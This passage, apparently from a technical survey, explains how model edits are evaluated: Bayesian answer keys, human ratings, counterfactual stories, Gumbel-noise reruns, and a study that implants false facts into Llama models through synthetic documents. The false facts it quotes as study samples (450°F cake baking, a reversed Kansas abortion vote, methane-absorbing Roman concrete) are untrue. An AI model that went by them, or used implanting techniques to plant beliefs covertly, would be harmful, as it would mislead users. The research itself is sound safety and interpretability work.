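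A program then wrote short sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". For about 80% of the facts, it chose between the true object and a random wrong one. For the other 20%, it drew the object from the distribution for everyone who shared a related property, such as the occupations of all graduates of that school. It wrote ten sentences for each fact and made sure at least six agreed, so that a network could learn a definite answer. It also wrote sentences stating that claims were true or false, and others that combined claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus contained 100,000 facts, 2.4 million sentences and 204 million tokens.

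The Bayesian model mostly counts sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object, then adds the real ones:

p(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / Σ(1 + n)

Here nₒ is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, and the sum covers all possible objects. If there are five possible schools and eight of the ten sentences about a person name school A, the probability of school A is 9/15, or 60%.

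The Bayesian model treats an edit as some number of new sentences. Hase and colleagues used the smallest number that raised the new object's probability to at least 95%. If none of the ten sentences mentioned school B, the edit would have to count as 265 sentences, since (1 + 265)/(15 + 265) = 95%.

To predict an occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the schools that the person may have attended:

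p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

Suppose 70% of the graduates of school A and 20% of the graduates of school B are politicians, and an edit changes a person's school from A to B. If school B is now certain, the probability that the person is a politician should fall from 70% to 20%. If B has a probability of 95% and A keeps the other 5%, it should fall to 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 70% = 22.5%. An edited model that outputs school B but still gives "politician" a probability of 65% has failed, because the edit changed the school without updating the occupation to match.

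Comparing exact probabilities can also catch errors that checking only the most likely answer would miss. Suppose half of the graduates of school B are architects. An edited model that gives "architect" 50% and "politician" 45% has the right top answer, but its probability for "politician" is about twice the correct value.

### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter language model from scratch on this corpus, and the model memorized over 90% of the facts. They made each edit with 40 small training steps restricted to a rank-one change to the feed-forward networks, a method very similar to ROME. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's, before and after the edit. The last column covers only edits that should have changed the answer about the dependent fact.

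| Fact tested | All edits | Edits with a new dependent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 93 → 76 | 97 → 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 92 → 91 | 91 → 90 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 92 → 92 | 98 → 98 |

The edits always worked on the edited sentence and left other subjects nearly untouched, but they almost never changed a dependent answer that should have changed. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but not the new occupation. The 76% average for all edits greatly understates this failure because many edits required no change to a dependent answer.

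The probabilities followed the same pattern. For edits that should have changed a dependent answer, the average gap between the language model's and the Bayesian model's probabilities fell from 0.20 to 0.04 for the edited fact but rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for the dependent one. When Hase and colleagues used edits to correct facts the language model had learned wrongly, 97% of its dependent answers still agreed with the Bayesian model's, so the edits don't seem to have simply disrupted the dependent facts.

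They also ran consistency checks, which don't need the Bayesian model. For example, the probability that Coates attended San Salvador University should equal the probability that the sentence stating this is true. The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.40 before the edits and 0.52 afterward. The checks for "and" and "or" are less reliable because they multiply the probabilities of two claims, which is correct only if the claims are independent. Pairing each edited claim with a random one makes independence a fair approximation.

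*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) offers one explanation for results like these. Like adversarial attacks, editing methods take the easiest route to a target output, so they may use a shortcut that yields the new words without changing what the model has learned about their meaning.

The corpus may partly explain this result, though, because it repeats each person's occupation so often that a language model can learn the occupation from the name alone and never connect it with the school. The simplified Othello game in which every disc's square determined its color had the same problem. As with the beakers, a tester could check this by giving the unedited model a text that states the new school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model was small and lacked some basic logical skills, and that edits to a larger model might work better.

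### Correct relative to a prior and a corpus

The Bayesian answers are exact, but they depend on choices that Hase and colleagues made, such as the prior, which here means the imaginary observations that the Bayesian model starts with. In the example with five schools, school A had a probability of 60% after appearing in eight sentences out of ten. With 100 possible schools, its probability after the same sentences would be only 9/110, or about 8%. A language model that had learned the frequencies in the corpus would give it about 80%. Effects like this might explain some of the large gaps before any edits, so the change in the gap is more informative than the gap's size.

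The Bayesian model also updates probabilities only from cause to effect. Suppose a person is equally likely to have attended school A or B, whose students become politicians with probability 0.7 and 0.2, and an edit makes the person a politician. If the edit is treated as evidence, the probability of school A should rise to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. The Bayesian model would leave it at 50%, because it learns about schools only from sentences about schools. This is correct if the edit changes the person's occupation and leaves their past alone, as in Lewis's usual reading. But Hase and colleagues describe edits as new evidence, and evidence about an effect normally changes the probability of its cause.

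The treatment of Coates's occupation is even more debatable. Everyone who attended the same school has the same probabilities for each occupation, so once her school changes, the Bayesian model gives no special weight to the sentences that call Coates a Hollywood producer. This suits the artificial world, where the program drew those sentences from the distribution for her old school. In real life, someone who found out that a well-known producer had attended a different university would still believe that she was a producer. A language model that kept the old occupation would be right by this real-life standard, but the Bayesian standard would count its answer as an error.

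Hase and colleagues suggest other Bayesian models. One would learn from the data which properties affect each other. Another would share evidence between similar schools, since graduates of Harvard and Yale may have similar jobs. Each could give a different correct probability after the same edit.

A tester could build a similar standard for Ruth by generating thousands of stories in which people who find a door locked knock 60% of the time, look for a key 30% of the time and leave 10% of the time. After training a model on these stories and editing its internal state to change a door from open to locked, the tester would know how often the model should write each continuation. Nobody has set those percentages for a model trained on ordinary text, so a tester who picked 60% for knocking would be scoring the model against a guess.

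## Free text about edited people and places: human readers as judges

Readers can often tell that a passage doesn't fit a fact, such as a door being locked, without thinking in percentages. Several research teams have relied on this to judge what edited models write about real people, places and invented stories. One of the hardest cases comes from *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023). Its method, REMEDI, adds an attribute to a model's activations for a name, and the model then writes freely about the person or thing named.

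### What REMEDI trains for

The edit replaces one vector in one layer, at the last token of the name:

z = h_entity + W · h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the original vector, and h_attr is the average of the vectors that the model computes for a description such as "plays the oboe". The matrix W and the vector b turn the description into a change to the name, and REMEDI learns them from examples. Each example has a prompt ("John went to work at"), an attribute ("plays the oboe") and a target that should follow ("the concert hall"). Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

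L = L_target + λ₁ · L_prior + λ₂ · L_KL

- L_target = −log p(target | prompt, z). This falls as the edited model gives "the concert hall" a higher probability.
- L_prior = log p(old answer | prompt, z). This falls as the model gives a lower probability to what it would have written before.
- L_KL = Σ D_KL(p(· | text so far, z) ‖ p(· | text so far)). This compares the edited and unedited predictions for each word between the name and the answer, and it falls as they become more alike.

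Together, the terms define correct behavior as making the target more likely and the old fact less likely, while leaving the predictions for the words in between unchanged. Each part is a sensible rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. For example, an oboist might work at a school. Making the old answer less likely suits the location of London Bridge but not the names of Prince's siblings, because a new sibling doesn't replace the others. And an oboist is more likely than most people to rehearse, so even the prediction for the word right after "John" should change a little.

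REMEDI trains on output words, so unseen cases are a better test of whether it changed the model's record of John. On the CounterFact benchmark, the edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 95.5% of cases with unseen attributes and 99.5% of cases with familiar ones.

One of the tests had an answer key, because Hernandez and colleagues used short biographies from the internet that were labeled with each person's occupation. They gave GPT-J one sentence from each biography, with only a first name, and had it rank 28 occupations. GPT-J ranked the right one first 55% of the time, and REMEDI raised this to 71%. For a sentence about Anita's legal office, the unedited model chose nurse and the edited model chose attorney. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because Llama 2, a later model with 13 billion parameters, scored 71% without any edit and 72% with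 one.

The key also covers only the occupation. After reading a sentence saying that Jamie trains athletes, mostly golfers, the edited model described him as a professor of dietetics with degrees from Minnesota and Miami. Nothing in the sentence supports the degrees, but no score penalizes the model for adding them.

### A composer born in Venice

Hernandez and colleagues also overwrote facts that GPT-J had learned in training. One edit gave the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute "domain of activity is opera". GPT-J then described him as an opera composer who was born in Venice and had studied in Rome. When they stated the same attribute in the prompt instead, GPT-J still described him as a mathematician.

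Euler came from Basel, so the edit changed a fact it was not meant to change. Hernandez and colleagues accept that the text has lost some of Euler's identity as a Swiss academic. They defend the change as reflecting a real connection between facts, since opera is more closely associated with Italy than with Switzerland.

That defense is strongest if the edit counts as news about who Euler was. A reader who knew only that Euler composed operas should think he was more likely to be Italian than Swiss. But GPT-J had other information about him. If its odds were 10,000 to 1 for Basel over Venice as his birthplace, and someone born in Venice is 50 times as likely to compose operas as someone born in Basel, then the odds after the news should still be 200 to 1 for Basel.

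If the edit instead means that Euler would have gone into opera after the same early life, he should still come from Basel unless we allow backtracking.

The name might also now refer to someone else. Hernandez and colleagues give this as one use for their method, since a user might want the model to write about the second London Bridge, in Arizona. An opera composer who only shares Leonhard Euler's name could come from any country. Something like this can happen by accident. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that moved Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, after which the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of that name born in the 1980s. In a passage about a related person, the original Guimard was unchanged.

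Rosati and colleagues provide some evidence of what people do with an edit like Euler's. They wrote passages "as if the edit was true", including one for an edit that changes the jazz musician Olu Dara's genre to opera. In their passage, Dara sings the lead as a tenor, his real album is a jazz opera, and he still comes from Natchez, Mississippi. The writers could see the true facts and had to mention his birthplace, which made it easier to keep, but the passage is coherent.

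Venice is therefore best counted as an error if the edit is meant to be about the historical Euler. But a single passage is weak evidence of how large the error is, because GPT-J produced the Euler text by taking the most probable token at every step, and a small shift in probability could have replaced one city with another. A tester could measure the probabilities of Basel and Venice before and after the edit.

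### Fluent, recognizable and possibly wrong

The fluency score that Hernandez and colleagues use comes from Meng and colleagues. It is the entropy of the word pairs and triples in a text:

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

Here f(k) is the share of all pairs (or triples) that are k, and the score is a weighted average of the pair and triple entropies. A text with eight different pairs, each occurring once, has a pair entropy of 3, while a text that only repeats "medicine" has an entropy of 0. Published scores are around 600, apparently because researchers multiply the entropy by 100.

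Hernandez and colleagues test whether the subject is still recognizable by having the model complete "Leonhard Euler is" before and after the edit. They compare the words in the two texts, giving less weight to common ones, and call the similarity "essence". The table gives their results for GPT-J on CounterFact.

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
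| Name replaced by that of another subject with the new property | 79.9 | 613.3 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| Further training on the fact | 100.0 | 381.3 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 620.1 | 27.0 |

Replacing the name gives a useful low baseline for essence, because the text is then about something else entirely. There is no equivalent upper reference, because a correct edit can lower the score. A good passage about Euler the composer should drop "number theory" and "calculus", while a model that ignores the edit keeps them and scores higher. This probably explains part of why stating the fact in the prompt scores high. Further training also scores above REMEDI, although its low fluency shows that the text is very repetitive.

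Low essence is still a useful warning. After an edit that changed Wiener schnitzel's origin to Japan, GPT-J described the dish as a Japanese anime series. The text is fluent and includes the new fact, but it is no longer about food.

For everyday objects, Hernandez and colleagues found a way to use human judgments about consequences without having anyone judge the edited text. They took a psychological dataset in which people list the typical features of 541 things, such as olives and airplanes, with thirty people for each. From these lists, they estimated how often one feature accompanies another:

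p(f₂ | f₁) = (1/N) Σ p(f₂ | c) · p(f₁ | c)

The sum is over concepts c. The term p(f | c) is the share of people who listed feature f for c, and N is the number of concepts for which anyone listed f₁. If an edit makes olives metal, features that usually go with metal, such as being shiny, should become more likely.

REMEDI raised the probability of related features by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. It changed the probability of unrelated features by only 0.2 points. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the human ones rose from 0.11 to 0.29.

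The human figures only approximate the probabilities they stand for. If half the people list "metal" for every metal object and everyone lists "shiny", the formula gives 50%, even though every metal object is shiny. This matters less for a correlation than for a comparison of exact values. A more serious limit is that the lists describe ordinary olives and ordinary metal things, and no one was asked about metal olives. After the edits, the correlation between the model's probabilities for a concept's original features and the human lists fell from 0.26 to 0.19. Some of that drop is correct, since a metal olive isn't edible, but the lists don't show which changes are correct and which are damage.

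### Asking people to rate the text

Meng and colleagues had fifteen unpaid volunteers each compare ten sets of three passages, which gave three opinions on each of 50 edits. In each set, one passage came from the unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after a ROME edit, and one from the model after further training with a limit on how far the weights could move. The volunteers picked the most and least consistent passages in each set and the most and least fluent. The instructions defined a consistent passage as one that fits "a world in which that fact is true".

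Readers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's passage as more consistent than the other edited one. They were also 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent, although the entropy scores were nearly the same (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for the other method). The readers noticed awkward writing that didn't show up in the entropy score, which is based on counts of word pairs.

The readers agreed more on some questions than on others. In all three of the randomly chosen cases that Meng and colleagues printed, every reader ranked ROME's passage as the most consistent. But in one of those cases, where the edit changed a footballer into a baseball outfielder, each reader chose a different passage as the most fluent.

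In another printed case, the edit made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa play baseball, and ROME's passage called him "the first African-American in the big leagues", although Hossa is Slovak. All three readers ranked this passage first for both consistency and fluency. They were right to, because it treats him as a baseball player and they could only compare it with the other two passages. A ranking shows which of the three passages is best, but not whether any of them is acceptable. Because the consistency question covers only the new fact, it also doesn't penalize a passage for getting old facts wrong.

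Rosati and colleagues also asked raters about the old facts. For each edit, they used one passage about the subject and another about something closely related, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. The passages came from an unedited Llama 2 model, the same model after ROME edits, and the researchers themselves. Eight graduate students in computer science each read nine pairs of passages and rated their agreement with nine statements about each pair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

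They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings assigned at random give about 0. The overall figure was only about 0.34, even after they had replaced some of the raters because of poor agreement. It varied greatly with the question:

| What the raters judged | α |
|---|---|
| Whether the text reflects the new fact | 0.55 |
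| Whether most old facts are still true | 0.21 |
| Whether the text sounds natural | 0.21 |
| Whether it stays on topic | 0.09 |
| Whether the two passages contradict each other | 0.01 |
| Whether a passage contradicts itself | −0.02 |

Readers can therefore judge fairly reliably whether an edit took effect, but their ratings of what should have stayed the same are much less dependable. Alpha for contradictions may be low because most passages contained none, rather than because readers can't recognize them. When nearly all the ratings are high, a few stray low ones are enough to bring alpha close to zero.

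The instructions for the old facts also conflict with those for the new one. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the related passage still places the Champ de Mars in Paris, near the tower. Raters following the guide would mark "strongly disagree" for reflecting the new fact and "strongly agree" for keeping the old ones. If the passage moves the park to Rome as well, the two ratings swap, so a model can't get full marks on both, wherever it puts the park. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some edits should change other facts, and suggest using the scores to measure the trade-off. But the scores can't show whether the model put the park in the right city until someone decides whether it should move with the tower.

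Readers agreed more when the question was narrower. Four of the researchers read a passage next to a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and marked whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or did neither. Their alpha was 0.65. Some of the improvement may be because they were more practiced than the students, but the task also requires less interpretation.

The human passages got the highest ratings on every measure. The unedited model was rated above the ROME-edited one on almost everything except the new fact and staying on topic. Short tests had shown little of this, and their scores had correlations of at most 0.17 with the ratings of the longer text. Rosati and colleagues also found no relationship between the automatic consistency score of Meng and colleagues and human ratings of the old facts. The score was designed to test the new fact, so this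 finding counts less against it than it might seem to.

### Stories with rewritten endings

People can write the expected output themselves instead of rating a model's text. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019; not the Qin team that compared gradients) had workers do this for thousands of five-sentence stories. One worker replaced the second sentence with a contrary one, so that at least one later sentence no longer fit. Another then changed the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. For example, if Pierre's Halloween costume changes from a vampire to a werewolf, the second worker replaces his black cape with a brown sweater.

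The researchers fed the changed sentence to versions of GPT and GPT-2, which wrote new endings, rather than editing the models' activations. But the same endings could serve as expected output for an edit to Ruth's story. Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *DTO* (2026), a paper on training models to rewrite stories, evaluates its method on it.

Telling people to change little strongly affects what they write. In one story, Alec buys his daughter blocks with letters on them, and she makes words. In the changed version, Alec can't afford new blocks, so the worker had him make lettered blocks himself and kept the rest of the ending. In another changed story, Ana no longer likes the idea of piercing her baby's ears, so she sticks tiny diamond stickers on them instead. These are good stories, but not especially likely ones, since a father who can't afford blocks will more often go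 without.

This resembles the mistake to avoid under Lewis's account of counterfactuals, where a broken lock lets Ruth's story end as it did originally. A worker following the same instruction might write that Ruth "found the key under the mat, let herself in and put the parcel on the workbench". That continuation is acceptable, but a model that has Ruth go home again isn't wrong just because its continuation is different.

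Qin and colleagues collected three new endings per story for development and four for testing, which allows for some of this variety. They then compared word-overlap scores with readers' judgments. Two workers rated each of 100 endings from each of 14 models, answering three questions on a three-point scale. Agreement between the workers, measured by alpha, averaged 0.42. Human endings scored 2.52 on whether they respected the changed sentence, and the best model's endings scored 2.07.

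Automatic scores tended to be higher for endings that readers rated worse at respecting the change. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with the reference endings, had a correlation of 0.68 with readers' ratings of whether the ending was relevant to the original plot, but −0.18 with their ratings of whether it respected the change. One version of GPT had the highest BLEU score, 80.1 compared with 65.1 for human endings, but readers gave it the lowest rating for respecting the change.

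In one story, Rob trips over another player at a soccer game, apologizes and plays the best game of his life. In the changed version, he has taken up the guitar. A GPT-2 model trained on the rewritten endings had Rob trip over the guitar "during the song", apologize to "the other person" and play the best song of his life. Most of the words match the original ending, so they would also match a reference that was only lightly edited, but the events no longer make much sense. BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's vectors, did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* later proposed another score for the same task because of these shortcomings.

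For Ruth's door, readers' opinions are therefore a better guide than similarity to any written ending. A tester could have several people continue the story with the door locked, without telling them to preserve the original ending. Readers would then judge these continuations, the edited model's, and the unedited model's continuations of the reworded story, all mixed together and unlabeled. If the human continuations also fail on some question, the question is too strict.

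The questions should be narrow, such as whether the text treats the door as locked or whether Ruth still has the parcel. A few passages with obvious answers would show whether the readers were paying attention. If they agree on those but disagree about "she let herself in", that suggests the story leaves open whether Ruth has a key. The survey by Rosati and colleagues took each person about an hour for nine pairs of passages. Researchers often have another model do the grading, partly to save this time.

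### Seeing what an edit changed

Readers can judge an edit more easily if they can see exactly how it changed a text. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) convert a biography into a single vector, change the gender encoded in that vector, and use a second network to turn the result back into words. They call the new text a string counterfactual.

Five annotators judged the gender of the person described. After an edit from female to male, they read 82% of the biographies as male, up from 3%. After the opposite edit, they read 86% as female, up from 10%. Details other than gender also changed. The original biography of a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax mentions "a variety of different issues". After a strong edit to female, it describes a practice in family law, including child custody, and gives a different year for an award. The family law may reflect a stereotype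 in the vectors, while the year may just be an error from the network that turns vectors into text. To tell these apart, a reader would need a third version of the biography, converted to a vector and back with no edit. Avitan and colleagues made such versions to measure fluency, and it would be worth using them to compare content too.

When a model chooses tokens at random, its text can also differ by chance. If Ruth walks in before the edit and knocks after it, the edit might have caused the change, or the model might have made a different random choice. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this uncertainty in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by reusing the random choices that produced the original text.

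Their method relies on a way of sampling in which the model adds a random number to the score of every token and picks the highest total:

next token = argmax over w of [score(w) + noise(w)]

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, each token is chosen with exactly its usual probability. The noise is then the only source of randomness in the computation.

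Suppose "walked" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, while "knocked" has a score of 0.5 and noise of 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 1.6, so the model writes that Ruth walked. An edit then lowers the score of "walked" to 0 and raises that of "knocked" to 1.5. The totals become 0.3 and 2.6, so the model writes that Ruth knocked. Only the edit can have caused this change, because the noise stayed the same.

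The researcher usually has only the finished text, not the random noise used to sample it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw noise at random from the values that would have produced that text, then run the edited model with that noise. If the edit did nothing, the model produces exactly the same text.

When a prompt has nothing to do with the edit, the expected output is the original text, so the whole output can be checked against it. Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences. The edit had side effects by this standard, since the edited model's versions typically differed from the originals by about 10–15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

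Text about the Louvre has no such key. Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 passages that placed the museum in Paris and reran them through the edited model with the same sampling noise. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the new passages and still in Paris in the other 45.4%. This isn't the rate at which the edited model would write "Rome" in new text, because the reused noise came from runs that had produced "Paris".

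Other details changed too. In one passage, the original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the rerun, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as a sign that the edit was not minimal. But a museum in medieval Rome could well have been founded by a pope, just as an opera composer could well have come from Venice. The rerun shows that the edit changed the founder, but someone still has to judge whether that change was correct.

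Some differences late in a passage come only indirectly from the edit. The noise is tied to positions in the text, so if "New Zealand" replaces "Australia" and takes up one more token, every later word is generated with noise that originally applied to a different place in the sentence. From there on, the rerun is little better than a new random sample.

The result also depends on how we assume the model uses randomness to choose words. Suppose the next word after "Ruth" has a 50% chance of being "walked", 30% "knocked" and 20% "waited". Instead of adding Gumbel noise, a program could divide the range from 0 to 1 among the words in that order and pick the word whose share contains a random number. A draw of 0.75 gives "knocked". If an edit lowers "walked" to 20% and raises the others in proportion, to 48% and 32%, the same draw gives "waited". With Gumbel noise, the answer would have stayed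 "knocked", because that word already scored higher than "waited" and the edit didn't change their relative scores. Each method gives a word the same overall probability, so ordinary output can't show which one describes the model. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a long history in research on how people make choices.

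## Implanted false facts: a written scenario and a model as judge

Readers disagree about an edited passage partly because the edit leaves much of the changed world unstated. A tester can reduce this problem by describing that world in detail before looking at any answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) for 24 false facts, including the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each of Llama's answers fitted the false version of the world or the true one.

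They aimed to measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They define a deep belief as one that affects answers to related questions, survives challenges and produces activations similar to those for true statements.

### A scenario in place of a bare fact

Each fact comes with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, reasons and some consequences. One false fact is that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, though they actually voted to keep them. A database triple would contain only the false result, but the universe context also includes the margin (52% to 48%), a reason (high turnout in rural counties) and a consequence (a six-week ban that took effect immediately).

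Slocum and colleagues use these scenarios partly because a bare fact doesn't settle its own ripple effects. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, they ask, would the length of the year change, or would some mechanism preserve it? The answer depends on how strong gravity is, which the bare fact doesn't specify. If the Sun's pull at distance r is k/r³, a planet in a circular orbit takes

T = 2πr² / √k

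to go around once. The writer of the scenario can choose k so that the Earth's year stays at 365 days, and that becomes the expected answer by decision.

The choice has further consequences. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 1.52², or about 2.3, Earth years instead of 1.9. Circular orbits are also unstable under an inverse cube law, so a slight disturbance would send a planet spiraling into the Sun or away from it. The writer would have to invent something else to keep the planets in place for billions of years. A few paragraphs can settle the questions the writer thought of, but they still fit many possible worlds.

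The gaps in the cake scenario are less dramatic. Its bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla, but a tester would still have to guess how much sooner the hotter ovens wear out.

A scenario is a fair standard only if the edit conveys it to the model. Slocum and colleagues used the whole scenario to implant each fact, but an activation edit that locks Ruth's door conveys only that the door is locked. If the tester's scenario also says that the caretaker locked the door at five and that Ruth has no key, an edited model that has Ruth unlock the door contradicts the scenario but not the edit, because the edit didn't convey that she has no key.

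### Three ways to implant a fact

The simplest method was a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive versions for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best on a separate test.

The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights. It is based on MEMIT and adds a restriction meant to protect the model's other knowledge. It replaces one short phrase with another, such as "350F" with "450F" after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", so the researchers had to break each scenario into single sentences and rewrite each one in this form.

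The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that treated the scenario as true, and the researchers continued training the edited model on them. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

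This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed for stories with many connected parts. A sentence about the Kansas vote needs enough context to make sense on its own, but extra words interfere with the edit. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help, so the amount of data doesn't seem to explain its poor results.

### From cake temperatures to maintenance budgets

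Three tests check whether the model uses the fact when a question doesn't ask about it directly. For the cake fact, they look like this:

- **Downstream task:** write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a sample recipe.
- **Causal implication:** describe temperature-related safety procedures for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimate:** make a rough calculation of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

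The 24 facts fall into four groups. Nine are egregious, meaning they contradict basic knowledge, including the cake and gravity facts. Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last two groups are false versions of news events, five from before the model's training cutoff and five from after it.

The table summarizes the results of these tests and of two challenges described below.

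| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Uses most facts, but not egregious ones | Mostly fails | Uses most facts, but not egregious ones |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Often uses the fact | Mostly fails | Often uses the fact |
| Warning that training included something false | Large drop | Fails | Small drop |
| Debate with another model | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Keeps most facts, but not some egregious ones |

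More plausible false facts were easier to implant. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false version explained about 60% of the variation in most scores after training on documents. For the more plausible facts, 2,000 to 10,000 documents were enough, while adding more kept helping with egregious ones. One egregious claim is that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model's answers to direct questions agreed with this claim 80% of the time, compared with 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

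Scores for the latest news events are high partly because the researchers chose surprising real events. The unedited model often already rated the false version, in which the event didn't happen, as more likely. For these events, the improvement over the unedited model is therefore more informative than the final score.

For direct questions, training on paraphrases of the scenario worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it did much worse for indirect questions about consequences. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety integrates the fact more deeply. Alternatively, the varied documents may already contain some of the consequences. If one of them discusses burns from 450°F ovens, the model may answer a question about bakery safety well through recall rather than reasoning. To tell which, a tester could retrain the model without any documents that discuss bakery safety.

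Labeling each document as synthetic and false in a note at the top had little or no effect on how well the training worked, except for egregious facts. Replacing real institutions with invented ones made no difference. Hase and colleagues argued that the correct response to an edit depends on its source. By that standard, a model should learn little from a document labeled false, so a high score here is evidence of a successful implant but not of rational belief revision.

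### Warnings, debates and probes

The first challenge is a system prompt telling the model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. Asked about the Kansas vote under this prompt, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed with 52%. The models edited by system prompt and by AlphaEdit both answered that it had failed, as it did in reality.

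In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the implanted fact for four turns. Models trained on documents often argued back with details from the scenario. The difficulty of this test depends on Claude's arguments, some of which were poor. In the Kansas debate, Claude objected that so narrow a win couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, but a narrow majority has the same legal effect as a large one. A model may simply be right to reject that argument.

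Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the truth either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason before answering, on six of the false facts and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but settled on the implanted 450°F.

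Egregiously false facts were less stable. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text stating it. A tester who used only one type of question would miss this inconsistency.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe to separate true from false statements on unrelated topics, then applied it to the implanted facts. An implant passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. Most implanted facts, apart from the most egregious, passed after either prompting or training on documents. The model often abandoned prompted facts when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting change.

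They also built a harder test in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts together. They trained new probes to tell true from false, including among the implanted facts, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes classified most of the false facts as false. The ones they missed were all implanted with documents, and were the events from after the end of the training data and three of the five events from before it. These results don't prove that the model disbelieves the facts classified as false, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

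*What happens when you train models on false facts* used a probe to look at consequences as well. Its author trained two smaller Llama 3 models on the cake documents and measured the probability the probe gave to several kinds of statement being true, before and after training.

| Statements | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The cake claim | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
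| Related claims that should become likelier | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Negations of those related claims | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.35 |

In the larger of the two models, the probe's reading for the cake claim rose by 0.38, while its readings for the related claims barely changed. This doesn't contradict the results from the 70-billion-parameter model, because there were only 20 related claims and a probe's reading isn't the same as an answer. But it shows that a probe's reading for the implanted claim is a poor guide to the edit's effects on related claims.

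The same study found that obviously true and obviously false statements became harder to tell apart. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between them fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after the cake training. The author attributes the decline to training on falsehoods, but the gap fell to 0.75 after training on ordinary mathematics problems, so a change of subject alone could explain the decline. Two other control datasets left the gap almost unchanged.

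### How the judge counts an answer

Claude Sonnet 4 receives both scenarios, the question and the model's answer, then chooses the false version, the true version or "ambiguous". Ambiguous answers don't count toward the score. Excluding them makes sense when an answer could fit both versions, but the definition of ambiguity changes from test to test.

Suppose an answer about bakeries mentions neither temperature. Under the grading instructions for causal implications, an answer that doesn't mention a surprising false fact normally counts as agreeing with the true version. For Fermi estimates, the same omission is graded as ambiguous, and the answer is not counted. The table uses invented counts for two edited models that each answer 100 questions.

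| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers using 450°F | 30 | 60 |
| Answers using 350°F | 10 | 30 |
| Answers mentioning neither | 60 | 10 |
| Score if silent answers drop out | 30/40 = 75% | 60/90 = 67% |
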